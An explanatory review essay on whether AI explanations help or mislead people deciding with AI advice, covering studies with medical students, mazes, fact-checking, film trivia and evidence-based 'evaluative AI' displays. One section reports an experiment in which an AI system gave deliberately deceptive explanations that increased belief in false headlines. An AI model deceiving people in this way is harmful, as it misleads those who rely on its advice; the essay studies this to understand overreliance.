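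The user would still choose A, but only narrowly. On these averages, an explanation would change the choice only for users who were about 76 to 79 percent sure of their own answer. Real users vary around the average, so some explanations will change many more minds and others none.

### Why the average effect was still positive

GPT-4o was right often enough that explanations raised the average number of points students put on the right drug by 3.3 overall. This doesn't show that explanations improved the students' judgement, because simply following the aid more often would have raised the average, as with the used cars. A student who always put all 100 points on GPT-4o's recommendation would have averaged about 73 points on the right drug, while the four groups averaged between 67.7 and 72.1.

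If the effects stayed the same, explanations would lower the average only for an aid that was right less than 44 percent of the time. At GPT-4o's accuracy, they would do more harm than good only if a point lost on wrong advice mattered at least three and a half times as much as a point gained on right advice.

In an exploratory analysis, students who were accurate but unsure of their first answers gained 3.6 points from explanations of right advice and lost 12.4 from explanations of wrong advice. This was the only one of the four groups that did worse overall. Inaccurate but confident students gained the most, because explanations helped to correct their errors.

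The exact sizes of the main effects are uncertain because another draft of the same study, *AI Transparency Paradox*, by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, gives different figures: a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6. The directions of the effects are the same in both drafts.

The participants were also students, and practising doctors may be harder to persuade. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes an experiment in which lay people and primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from images. When the aid was wrong, lay people's accuracy fell by 21.1 percent with explanations from a language model and by 14.6 percent with the recommendation alone. The physicians were more resistant to explanations that contradicted their own judgement. With explanations, their confidence matched their accuracy better, but their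 diagnoses were no more accurate than with the recommendation alone.

Khanna and colleagues go much further than their data when they estimate the monetary value of explanations. They assume 500 million AI-assisted diagnoses a year worldwide and a cost of $11,000 per error, and calculate that explanations would be worth $1.82 billion a year if given to all doctors and $2.59 billion if given only to less competent doctors.

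These estimates extrapolate from one group of students to medicine worldwide, and they contain errors. The stated inputs give about 182 billion dollars for the first policy, a hundred times the published figure. The second estimate applies the gain among less competent doctors to all 500 million diagnoses, though only half the doctors would receive explanations. The average gain across all doctors would be less than 2.4 points, compared with 3.3 if everyone received explanations. The experiment therefore doesn't show that withholding explanations from competent doctors would be better.

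### Visual puzzles and law-school logic problems

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that explanations did not help with one kind of problem but helped a great deal with another. In their first study, 27 master's students solved visual puzzles by finding the missing panel of a pattern. They answered alone, then saw the aid's recommendation and then an explanation, and could change their answer after each. The explanation was either a paragraph by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had also supplied the recommendation, or a heatmap of the image regions that had most influenced a specialised program.

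After the recommendation, accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 percent and confidence hardly changed. The explanation then raised confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale but did not improve accuracy, which was 48.8 percent afterward. The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect on accuracy, and participants had already committed to an answer twice before they saw the explanation.

Before they saw any explanation, participants were much more likely to adopt the aid's answer if they had little confidence in their own. In the 206 cases where the aid contradicted their first answer, those with the lowest confidence adopted its answer 81.8 percent of the time, and those with the highest did so 35.9 percent of the time.

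In a second study with 100 students, the aid was wrong on four of every ten puzzles. Participants who saw Claude's explanations solved only 16.2 percent of the puzzles where the aid was wrong. Participants who saw a probability for every option did so 37.5 percent of the time. This comparison is weak because the probabilities came from a different program that made different errors, and the difference could be due to chance.

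The third study is the strongest evidence here against the view that explanations only persuade. Eighty students answered ten logic questions from the law-school admission test with advice from ChatGPT-5, which was again wrong on four of them. Twenty students saw each kind of display.

| Display | Agreed with right advice | Found the right answer despite wrong advice | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
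| Recommendation only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

ChatGPT-5's explanations helped students follow more of its correct advice and overcome more of its errors. Explanations that only made students more likely to accept any recommendation could not have done both. Students who saw the explanations were also more accurate than ChatGPT-5, which answered 60 percent of the questions correctly.

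One possible reason is that written logic is easier to check than a verbal description of a visual pattern. In a logic task, the question and the explanation are both in words, so a reader can look for the step that doesn't follow. Cohen and colleagues suggest this, but they changed the model and the quality of the explanations along with the task, so they can't isolate the cause.

The content of the explanations may have mattered just as much. The researchers asked ChatGPT-5 to write a sentence or two about each of the four answer options, not only to defend the one it chose, so students could have learned something about the right answer even when ChatGPT-5 recommended another. If so, the result is weaker evidence that people recognise when a one-sided argument is wrong, and better evidence that information about the alternatives helps them.

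The study was also small. The recovery rates of 47.5 and 27.5 percent correspond to 38 and 22 right answers out of 80 each. Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic for recovery and for overall accuracy, so one may be a copying error. Even with the best display, students failed to find the right answer on more than half of the questions where ChatGPT-5 was wrong.

### More agreement without better decisions

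*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 320 people recruited online predicted either whether a pupil would pass a course or whether a person's income was above a threshold. GPT-4o supplied recommendations, alone or with an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Participants followed the recommendation more often with a neutral explanation than with none, but their accuracy did not clearly change.

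GPT-4o was right on roughly 70 percent of the cases, so following it more often, whether it was right or wrong, should have improved accuracy a little. Accuracy didn't improve, and an exploratory analysis suggests this was because much of the extra agreement was with wrong recommendations.

But the experiment also counts against the simplest version of the persuasion view. Participants agreed with the aid most often when its explanation was neutral, and agreement seemed to fall when the explanation was worded to be extremely persuasive. The researchers had predicted that agreement would rise as the language became more persuasive. Participants may have found the exaggerated language suspicious. They also saw the right answer after every case, so they could learn that forceful language didn't guarantee the aid was right.

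Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, found a similar pattern in real decisions about which projects should advance in a competition. In the study, 228 evaluators screened 48 entries to a global health challenge run by MIT Solve, an organisation that supports social innovation. Some evaluators worked without AI, some saw an AI recommendation to pass or fail the entry, and some saw both the recommendation and the AI's reasons for it. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making*, the AI was GPT-4, and the evaluators were 72 experts and 156 non-expert community volunteers.

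Lane and colleagues found that evaluators who received GPT-4's recommendations, with or without reasons, made better decisions than those who had no help from it. Evaluators who saw reasons followed the recommendations more often than those who saw only the recommendations, but their decisions were no better. Evaluators were especially likely to agree when GPT-4 recommended rejection. Lane and colleagues also report some evidence that explanations led evaluators to reject unconventional entries with high potential.

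A later account is less favourable to explanations. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the researchers as finding that recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with reasons did not. Wright also reports that the reasons led to substantially more wrongful rejections. In both accounts, explanations increased compliance without improving decisions, but they differ on whether evaluators with explanations still did better than those working alone. A rejection counted as wrongful if an independent expert panel would have let the entry through, a less certain standard than the answer key of a medical exam.

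### Explanations designed to mislead

The experiments so far used explanations that a model had produced to support its own answer. MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes an experiment in which some explanations were deliberately false. Nearly 600 people judged whether news headlines were true and then received feedback from an honest or a deceptive AI system. The feedback was a verdict of true or false, either alone or with an AI-written explanation.

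Deceptive explanations increased belief in false headlines more than deceptive verdicts alone did, and they could change beliefs more than honest explanations could. People who were confident in their own knowledge were not reliably protected, and the misleading explanations sometimes influenced them more. Because these explanations were designed to deceive, the results don't establish how often an aid's ordinary mistakes will come with equally convincing explanations.

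In the same experiment, deceptive explanations influenced people less when they were logically invalid, for example because the stated reason had nothing to do with the headline. People can therefore notice at least some bad reasons, if the flaw is visible in the explanation itself.

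## The view that people check advice when checking is cheap enough

People need only a moment to notice that the reason given for a verdict has nothing to do with the headline. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that whether explanations help depends largely on how much effort this kind of checking takes. They think people choose, often without noticing, between relying on the aid and engaging with the case, either by working it out alone or by verifying the recommendation. Relying takes almost no effort, so people do it unless engaging seems worth the effort. For example, few people would send an automatically suggested reply to an important email from their boss without reading it.

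Vasconcelos and colleagues expect explanations to reduce overreliance only when checking them takes much less effort than doing the task. This could explain why explanations did so little in many earlier experiments. In one, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the explanation listed the calories of each ingredient. Checking the list took about as much guesswork as estimating the meal, so people unwilling to do the task had no reason to check the list either.

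### What a check is worth

We can put the argument in terms of money. A check is worth making if

$$e \cdot q \cdot V > w \cdot t.$$

Here $e$ is the share of recommendations that are wrong, $q$ is the share of those errors that the check catches, and $V$ is the value of getting a right answer instead of a wrong one. The cost of checking is the time it takes, $t$, multiplied by what the user's time is worth, $w$.

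Suppose the aid errs 20 percent of the time, a right answer pays 30 cents and checking catches 90 percent of errors. A check is then worth 0.2 × 0.9 × 30 = 5.4 cents on average. If a person's time is worth $12 an hour, checking is worthwhile only when it takes less than about 16 seconds. A 10-second check costs 3.3 cents of their time, and a one-minute check costs 20 cents.

Suppose a user can solve an easy problem in 10 seconds and a hard one in a minute. On the easy problem, the user has time to check the recommendation by solving the problem, so an explanation adds little. On the hard problem, the user should follow the aid unless it gives an explanation that takes only 10 seconds to check. An explanation that takes a minute to check would make no difference.

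The example assumes that someone who catches an error gets the correct answer without further effort, and that nobody rejects a correct recommendation by mistake. Checking is less useful if the user still has to work out the answer afterwards.

People therefore have less reason to check a better aid. If the aid errs only 5 percent of the time, a check is worth 1.35 cents, which justifies spending just 4 seconds on it. A user who spends 10 seconds checking the weaker aid is wrong in 2 cases out of 100. The same user should stop checking with the better aid, and will then be wrong in 5. The user is still better off once we count the time saved, but the extra errors may harm someone else, such as a patient.

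### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with recommendations from a simulated aid. The researchers set the aid to be right 80 percent of the time but did not tell participants this figure. Participants practised with feedback and then solved the test mazes without it.

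The usual explanation was a highlighted line from the start to the recommended exit. When the recommendation was wrong, the line passed through a wall. The researchers counted how often people chose the recommended exit when it was wrong. Someone guessing at random would do so 25 percent of the time.

| Study | Participants | What varied | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Maze size, and whether the path was highlighted | Highlighting reduced overreliance in hard mazes, with no clear effect in easy or medium ones |
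| 2 | 340, including 170 from Study 1 | Highlighted path or written directions | Overreliance was higher with written directions |
| 3 | 286, including 255 from Studies 1 and 2 | How obvious the display made the aid's error | None of the 15 people with the most obvious display over-relied |
| 4 | 114 | Payment of 1 or 50 cents per right answer | Overreliance was lower with the higher payment |
| 5 | 76 | Maze size, and the form of the explanation | People gave up more pay for explanations that were easy to read or came with harder mazes |

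The easy mazes were 10 squares wide, the medium ones 25 and the hard ones 50. Highlighting the path had a large estimated effect in the hard mazes. The estimates appear to be in log-odds. If so, the odds of following a wrong recommendation in these mazes were nearly six times as high without the highlighted path as with it. Highlighting also raised accuracy in the hard mazes, though this result was exploratory.

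There is less evidence that explanations help more as tasks get harder. The researchers expected an effect in the medium mazes but did not find a clear one. They also found no clear difference in the easy mazes and took this as confirmation that highlighting had no effect there, but their estimate was too uncertain to rule out a large effect in either direction. They had also picked easy mazes that all six people in a pre-test had solved, so there may have been little over-reliance for an explanation to reduce.

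In Study 2, the explanation was a list of directions such as "left, left, up, right", which people had to trace through the maze themselves. People with these directions did not clearly over-rely more or less than people with no explanation. This fits the cost-benefit account and is evidence against the idea that any explanation makes people more trusting. But a list of turns lacks the fluent argument that is supposed to make a language model's explanations persuasive, so it is a weak test of whether those explanations persuade people. The researchers also waited until after Study 1 to recruit everyone who saw written directions, instead of randomly assigning people to the two displays.

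Study 3 tried to make errors impossible to miss. One display stopped the line at the wall, and another continued it in blue beyond the wall. With the blue line, nobody chose the wrong exit that the aid recommended. Vasconcelos and colleagues take this as a sign that people won't follow an aid when they know it is wrong. But the result covers only about 45 decisions by 15 people, so the true rate of following wrong advice could easily be a few percent. The display also had to detect the aid's mistake, and an aid that could do that could withhold the recommendation instead.

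In Study 5, participants repeatedly chose between a recommendation alone for 100 credits and a recommendation with an explanation for fewer credits. The offer was supposed to move up or down until they were indifferent. They gave up about 19 more credits, worth roughly 2 cents, for a highlighted path than for written directions. The method may be flawed because the published rule sometimes raises the offer for the explanation after a participant has accepted a lower one. If the experiment used that rule, the final offers don't reliably show where people were indifferent. The results suggest that people value explanations that save effort, but not that they use them to catch errors.

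### How far the mazes generalise

A highlighted path through a maze is an unusually good explanation because an unbroken line from start to exit proves that the recommendation is right, and a line through a wall proves that the route is wrong. Few explanations outside puzzles offer this kind of proof. For example, a patient's laboratory values may be accurate without settling which drug is best. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that they used "perfect" explanations, and that highlights in image or text classification show only part of what produced a prediction.

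Before the mazes, they had tried a more ordinary task. In two preregistered studies, people answered questions about Wikipedia passages of one or five paragraphs, and the explanation, when given, highlighted the aid's answer in the text. The researchers found no large effect and stopped both studies early. They concluded that even five paragraphs were easy to skim. Among participants given five paragraphs and no explanation, 7 of 17 in one study and 17 of 57 in the other wrote that they had skimmed, scanned or searched the text.

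That may well be right, but it shows how easy it is to defend the account when its prediction fails. If explanations don't help, we can always suppose that the task was too easy or the explanation too hard to read. To avoid this, researchers would have to measure how long people need to do the task and how long they need to check the explanation, and only then predict the result.

The benefits of checking are just as hard to determine. In the first three maze studies, participants received $4 for about 20 minutes whether or not their answers were right, yet many still checked. Some said they enjoyed the mazes. A busy professional may instead have a reason to check but too little time. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians had no time to read explanations of individual predictions and asked instead for evidence that the tool had passed clinical validation.

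### Sources behind a link

Chatbots often also give users links to sources that they can check. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested links and explanations separately with 308 people. Each participant answered eight yes-or-no or two-option questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. They saw answers from a fictional assistant called Theta. The researchers had generated these in advance with GPT-4o, through ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity, asking for a defence of the wrong answer as well as the right one. Half of the answers each person saw were wrong.

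The table gives the share of people who agreed with Theta. The last two columns show the accuracy this implies if Theta is right half the time, as in the experiment, or 75 percent of the time, assuming people would behave the same way.

| Display | Agreed when right | Agreed when wrong | Accuracy, Theta right 50% | Accuracy, Theta right 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 55.9% |
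| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 63.0% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 63.0% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 65.7% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, as the persuasion view predicts. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. When people saw both an explanation and sources, they agreed with wrong answers about as often as when they saw the answer alone, but with right answers much more often. Showing both would be the best of the four displays for an assistant that is right more than about 57 percent of the time.

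Much of the agreement with wrong answers may be due to chance, because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil answered "yes" but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is just under half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7 percent of the time when the explanation was inconsistent, compared with 83.3 percent when it was consistent. GPT-4o produced the contradictions itself, and on only three questions, so those questions may just have been easier. Even so, agreement near 70 percent is a problem for the cost-benefit account, because participants needed only a moment's arithmetic to catch the Brazil error in a paragraph of fewer than 180 words.

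Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link, and 45 clicked at least one on all four questions that had them. People spent about 2.1 minutes on a question when they clicked and 1.1 minutes when they didn't. When Theta was wrong, they answered correctly 37.0 percent of the time if they clicked and 24.2 percent if they didn't. In the worked example, the benefit of a check is far too small to justify an extra minute, even if the check catches nearly every error. In this study, most people who clicked when Theta was wrong still answered incorrectly, so not clicking may have been a sensible use of their time. These links tended to lead to accurate and relevant pages, so clicking may help even less in everyday use, where links may be worse.

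Opening the sources explains only part of their apparent benefit. When Theta was wrong, people who had links but didn't click them were slightly more accurate than people without links (24.2 versus 19.5 percent), though this gap could be due to chance. People also chose whether to click, and those who did may be more careful people who would do better even without the sources.

### Documents inside the interface

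In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, participants could read the documents without leaving the page that showed Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's verdict. Sixty-four percent opened both documents for every claim, and only 3 of the 208 never opened any.

Participants checked far more than in Kim and colleagues' experiment, and lower effort is a plausible reason. But the two experiments also differed in many other ways. Warren and colleagues suggest that fact-checking may have felt more important than trivia, and that their explanations may have encouraged people to read the documents by quoting them. They had also told participants that the evidence was reasonably reliable.

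Participants seem to have used the explanations in place of some checking. Among people who saw only the verdict and its certainty, 83 percent opened all the documents, compared with 55 to 57 percent of those who also saw a written explanation. But the type of explanation did not significantly affect reliance. Participants used wrong verdicts 39 percent of the time with an explanation of the verdict, 32 percent with an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and 36 percent with neither. Each participant saw only four wrong verdicts, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

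If people read less but did no worse, the explanations may have saved them time. This depends on the explanations quoting the documents fairly. Misleadingly selected quotations would be most dangerous for readers who had stopped opening the originals, and Warren and colleagues warn that such cherry-picking could be highly persuasive.

Participants also relied more on the documents if they trusted the system less. The correlation was modest, at −.29, but in the direction the formula predicts, because someone who expects more errors has more to gain from checking. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

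Participants used right verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones. Every group had the documents, so the experiment did not test whether they caused this difference. Participants could either use the verdict or "do more research", and the second option did not commit them to an answer or require them to do the research. Rejecting a doubtful verdict was therefore easier than in most experiments, where people have to choose another answer and may be wrong.

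The researchers introduced this choice after trying the task on a few people who had to say whether each claim was true or false. Those people often read the documents and ignored the verdict and the explanation. With such easy access to the evidence, they didn't need the aid's advice, as the cost-benefit account would suggest. But the researchers needed people to look at the advice in order to study how they used it.

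### When the answer itself is unclear

A large maze takes effort to solve, but a patient person can be certain of the exit. Other decisions stay uncertain however long someone looks. For example, a medical scan may take no longer to read than the previous one and still leave two diagnoses open. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, studied this kind of uncertainty and found almost the reverse of the maze result.

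Their 200 participants did the same kind of task as in the experiment on long sittings, matching short biographies to one of five occupations with a simple statistical model's advice. About half of them also saw highlights on the words that counted for and against the model's choice. To measure difficulty, the researchers used people's answers without the aid. If $a$ is the share who picked the most popular answer, the difficulty of a biography is

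$$d = 1 - \frac{a - 0.2}{0.8}.$$

This measure is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the answers are spread evenly over the five options. The 14 biographies with wrong recommendations ranged from 0.10, where 92 percent of people gave the same answer, to 0.66, where 47 percent did. The researchers had chosen biographies where most people in a pre-study disagreed with the model, which made people less likely to agree with it by chance.

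People followed wrong recommendations much more often as the biographies became harder. On easy biographies, highlights reduced this overreliance, but the benefit shrank as difficulty rose. According to the fitted results, it disappeared at a difficulty of about 0.5, where 60 percent of unaided people agree. On the hardest biographies, people agreed with wrong advice slightly more often with highlights, though Zhang and colleagues treat this only as a possible trend.

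The evidence for the pattern is moderate. The effect of highlights on agreement changed significantly with difficulty (p = .039), but their effect on accuracy did not (p = .118). The researchers also grouped the biographies into easy, medium and hard and compared each display with unaided answers. The two displays did not differ significantly in any group.

Zhang and colleagues think people need some idea of the right answer before they can check an explanation. For example, if a biography clearly describes a surgeon, highlights on the words that led the model to "teacher" will look wrong. But highlights for either answer will look reasonable when the biography could describe a physician or a psychologist.

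This is consistent with the cost-benefit account if some checks catch few errors. With the figures from the worked example, a 10-second check that catches 90 percent of errors is worth making. If it catches only 20 percent, it is worth only 1.2 cents, and the user should follow the aid without checking. Making an explanation quicker to read would not help much, because the reader still couldn't tell whether it was right.

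People over-relied on the AI even for the easiest biographies, and highlights helped there. This fits the account less well, since it predicts little benefit from explanations when people can easily decide alone. Zhang and colleagues had expected no benefit. Perhaps some participants read the recommendation first and only glanced at the biography, and an odd highlight made them look again.

The same distinction may explain why two experiments had different results. ChatGPT-5's explanations helped people reject its errors on logic problems, which a careful reader could check from the text. GPT-4o's explanations led medical students to give up right answers when they had to judge which drug a patient's accurate test results supported. The experiments differed in many other ways, so this is only a possible reading of their results.

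### Paying people to be accurate

If people weigh effort against reward, they should rely less on a faulty aid when more money depends on the answer. The fourth maze study found this. Participants earned 1 cent per right answer in one half of the experiment and 50 cents in the other, and over-relied less at the higher rate. In the worked example, 1 cent would justify about half a second of checking and 50 cents about 27 seconds.

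Highlighting the path had a larger estimated effect than this fifty-fold rise in pay. This rough comparison suggests that making advice easier to check may have more effect than giving people a stronger reason to check it, at least in a task where the explanation exposes the error.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested payment with advice that was almost always wrong. Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always decline to answer. Some could also consult the language model Step 3.5 Flash, which the researchers chose because it got nearly all these questions wrong.

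In the first experiment, people without the model declined to answer 36 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for people who could consult it. Three later experiments added payment. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and received nothing for declining. The table shows the results for people with the model and for people without it who faced the same payments.

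| Experiment | Right answers with the model, unpaid → paid | Declined with the model, unpaid → paid | Declined without the model, paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment explained once | 10% → 17% | 1% → 2% | 21% |
| Reminder before every question | 11% → 16% | 2% → 8% | 41% |
| Advice shown automatically | 7% → 14% | 1% → 7% | 39% |

Payment made people more accurate when they had the model. In the two experiments where they could choose whether to ask for its advice, payment also led them to ask less often, as the cost-benefit account predicts. With a reminder before every question, requests fell from 5.27 to 4.53 out of six. But people still asked for advice on about three quarters of the questions, and they declined to answer far less often than those without the model.

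The researchers expected the model to weaken the effect of payment on people's willingness to decline, but they found no clear sign of this in any of the three experiments. Access to the model made people decline much less often whether or not money was at stake.

Laziness is probably not the whole reason. When gains and losses are equal, someone who wants to earn money should answer whenever they think they are probably right. In the first paid experiment, people with access to the model reported an average confidence of 73.5, compared with 37.7 for people without it. If we read 73.5 as a percentage, the people with access expected to gain nearly 5 cents per answer. Only 17 percent of their answers were right, so they lost an average of more than 6 cents per answer.

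These people had badly misjudged how often the advice was right, and how worthwhile a check seems depends on that judgement. Someone who believes that an aid errs 5 percent of the time will see little reason to check it, even if it errs on nearly every question. With a higher payment, people lose more money for each error they miss, but they get no information about how often the aid errs.

The participants' mistake was understandable, because the researchers had deliberately picked questions that the model got wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues also tried GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and all three often answered correctly except on the hardest question. Someone used to such models would have had good reason to expect useful advice.

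## The view that aids should show evidence for and against instead of a recommendation

In the film experiments, payment and reminders only slightly reduced people's use of a model that was nearly always wrong. The computer scientist Tim Miller proposes changing the aid instead. His approach, evaluative AI, would replace the recommendation with evidence for and against each answer.

### What a recommendation does to the user

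Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, asks readers to imagine two friends, Bluster and Prudence, who both have excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do, even when unsure, and then defends it. Prudence asks what you have in mind, gives you points for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise, but never gives an answer. When he asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster. (The names may have helped.)

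Miller's first complaint about Bluster is that users lose control over which answer they get information about, because the aid's recommendation determines it. Suppose a doctor suspects melanoma, but the program's answer is basal cell carcinoma, a different skin cancer. The program can give reasons for its answer, and perhaps reasons against melanoma, but the doctor never sees the case for melanoma. Miller calls such explanations persuasive because they contain only what favours the recommended answer.

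He also thinks that a recommendation causes *fixation*, in which people look for support for one hypothesis and neglect the others. He cites Jenny Rudolph's 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists. Those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, but those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. If this holds more widely, a useful aid would help people look for evidence against their first guess.

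A recommendation also gives the user a second question to answer. A doctor looking at a lesion wants to know which disease would explain it. Once a program has answered "melanoma", the doctor must also work out why it gave that answer, and most explanations help only with this second question. Miller thinks that making people wait for the recommendation, or decide before they see it, doesn't solve the problem. He compares it to Bluster pausing before speaking.

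His own prototype is for diagnosing skin lesions. It highlights the three diseases, out of seven, that it rates as likely, and the doctor picks one to examine. For basal cell carcinoma, the screen lists the lesion's position on the back, its colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for, and its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against. The doctor then makes the diagnosis.

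However, highlighting three of seven diseases is already a kind of advice. If the patient has one of the other four, the display steers the doctor away from the right answer, much as a wrong recommendation would. A longer shortlist makes this less likely but gives the doctor more diseases to consider.

Miller admits that people who ignore recommendations and explanations may ignore evidence too. He hopes they will engage more if they control what they see and can reason in their usual way, but this is a conjecture. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) later found limited engagement with the evidence and no significant improvement in decisions.

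Miller also expects evaluative AI to take more mental effort and be less popular with users. He therefore proposes it for medium- or high-stakes decisions that people make infrequently and have time to think about. He accepts that recommendations may work best for decisions at scale. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, suggests medicine, law and critical infrastructure as suitable fields.

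### Weight of evidence

To build such a display, a program needs a measure of how strongly each fact favours each answer. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, use the *weight of evidence*, which goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. It is the logarithm of how much more probable a fact is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false:

$$\text{woe}(h \mid x) = \log \frac{P(x \mid h)}{P(x \mid \text{not } h)}.$$

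Here $h$ is the hypothesis, such as "this house is in the high price class", and $x$ is a fact about the house. A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative weight counts against it, and a weight of zero makes no difference. By Bayes' rule, if the facts are independent, the user can add their weights to the logarithm of the prior odds (the odds before seeing any facts) to get the logarithm of the new odds.

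Suppose that houses fall into three equally common price classes: low, medium and high. The prior odds of "high" are then 1 to 2. A display for one house might contain these facts:

| Fact | How many times as probable if the price is high | Weight of evidence for "high" |
|---|---|---|
| Good construction | 3 | +1.10 |
| Old house | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| Good location | 2 | +0.69 |

Multiplying the prior odds by the three ratios gives

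$$\frac{1}{2} \times 3 \times 0.5 \times 2 = 1.5,$$

which is a probability of 60 percent.

Suppose the user knows that a new motorway runs past the house, so the location rating is out of date. Without the location, the odds are 0.75 and the probability is 43 percent. An advantage of showing the evidence piece by piece is that the user can make this correction. Someone who had seen only "high, 60 percent" would have known that the figure was too high, but not by how much.

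Le and colleagues describe this kind of adjustment by multiplying each weight by a factor $\gamma_i$ that reflects how important the user thinks the fact is:

$$\text{woe}(h) = \sum_i \gamma_i \, \text{woe}(h \mid x_i).$$

A factor of 0.5 for the location would give a probability of 51 percent. A factor of 0 removes a fact. The paper's example is hair in a photograph of a skin lesion, which the program may weight heavily even though a clinician knows it is irrelevant.

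Users can also discount evidence they should have kept. Le and colleagues told participants in their house-price experiment that kitchens, fireplaces and air conditioning mattered less because they are easier to fix. But if houses with poor kitchens sell for less, a poor kitchen is good evidence of a low price, however easily the next owner could replace it. A fact's weight already reflects how well it separates expensive houses from cheaper ones, so a user who reduces the weight because the fact seems minor is allowing for its importance twice.

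Users can also easily forget the prior odds, because the display's bars show only the weights. The three ratios in the example multiply to 3, and a user who read this as odds of 3 to 1 would be 75 percent sure of "high", when the correct figure is 60 percent. With three equally common classes, each class starts at odds of 1 to 2, so the evidence has to more than double the odds before a class is more likely than not.

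### When the weights add up wrongly

The sum is reliable only if each fact adds new information. Suppose the program also uses the kitchen, and a good kitchen is three times as probable in a high-priced house. If well-built houses always have good kitchens and other houses never do, the kitchen adds no information beyond the construction, and the probability of "high" should stay at 60 percent. A program that treats the two facts as independent will multiply the odds by 3 again, to 4.5, which gives 82 percent. One more fact like this would raise the program's estimate to 93 percent.

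Real features usually overlap only in part, so the exaggeration is smaller, but it can still be serious. Le and colleagues used a naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical model that assumes independence. Its six features were construction quality, age, location, kitchen quality, fireplaces and central air conditioning. Construction quality and kitchen quality are probably related, but the display doesn't warn users of this, and two long bars look like two separate reasons. The advice to give kitchens less importance may have helped a little by reducing the weight of evidence that the program had partly counted twice.

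With three or more classes, adding the weights can favor the wrong class even if the features are independent within each class. Suppose low-, medium- and high-priced houses are equally common. One feature occurs in 80 percent of low-priced houses, 15 percent of medium-priced ones and 5 percent of high-priced ones, and another occurs in 10, 60 and 30 percent. For a house with both features, the correct probabilities are 43 percent for "low" and 49 percent for "medium", but adding the weights gives 47 percent for "low" and 35 percent for "medium".

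This happens because "not low" combines medium-priced and high-priced houses. Both features are more common in medium-priced houses, so they tend to occur together within the combined group. Le and colleagues write that, when all classes are equally common, a program can choose the one with the largest total weight. This is correct for two classes but can fail for three, and a user who compares the totals by eye can make the same error.

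A display of evidence for and against could use computational argumentation instead of these weights. This family of methods represents reasons as arguments that support or attack one another. Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose this approach in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*. They think it would make the evidence easier for users to contest, and would let several models with different sources and styles of reasoning debate a hypothesis. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* is a position paper that sets a research agenda, and it doesn't test whether people would decide better with such a display.

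### The house-price experiment

Le and colleagues recruited 302 people online in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. After three practice questions, each participant judged whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price, dividing 100 points among the three classes. Everyone saw the six facts about each house. What else they saw depended on their group:

- The recommendation group (102 people) saw the program's answer and the weights for that answer.
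- The explanation-only group (99 people) saw the same weights, but neither the answer nor the name of the class that the weights referred to.
- The all-classes group (101 people) could select any of the three classes and see its weights, but did not see the program's answer.

The program was wrong on six of the 12 houses, and participants did not know this. They earned at least £4, plus £2 if they got nine houses right. Someone who always followed the program would have got six right and missed the bonus.

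| | Recommendation | Explanation only | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Under-reliance | 17.8% | 41.2% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Average time in minutes | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

Overreliance was about 20 points lower in both groups that did not see the recommendation. Evidence for all three classes reduced it no more than the unlabelled weights did, but it prevented most of the extra under-reliance. Under-reliance was 24 percent in the all-classes group and 41 percent in the explanation-only group.

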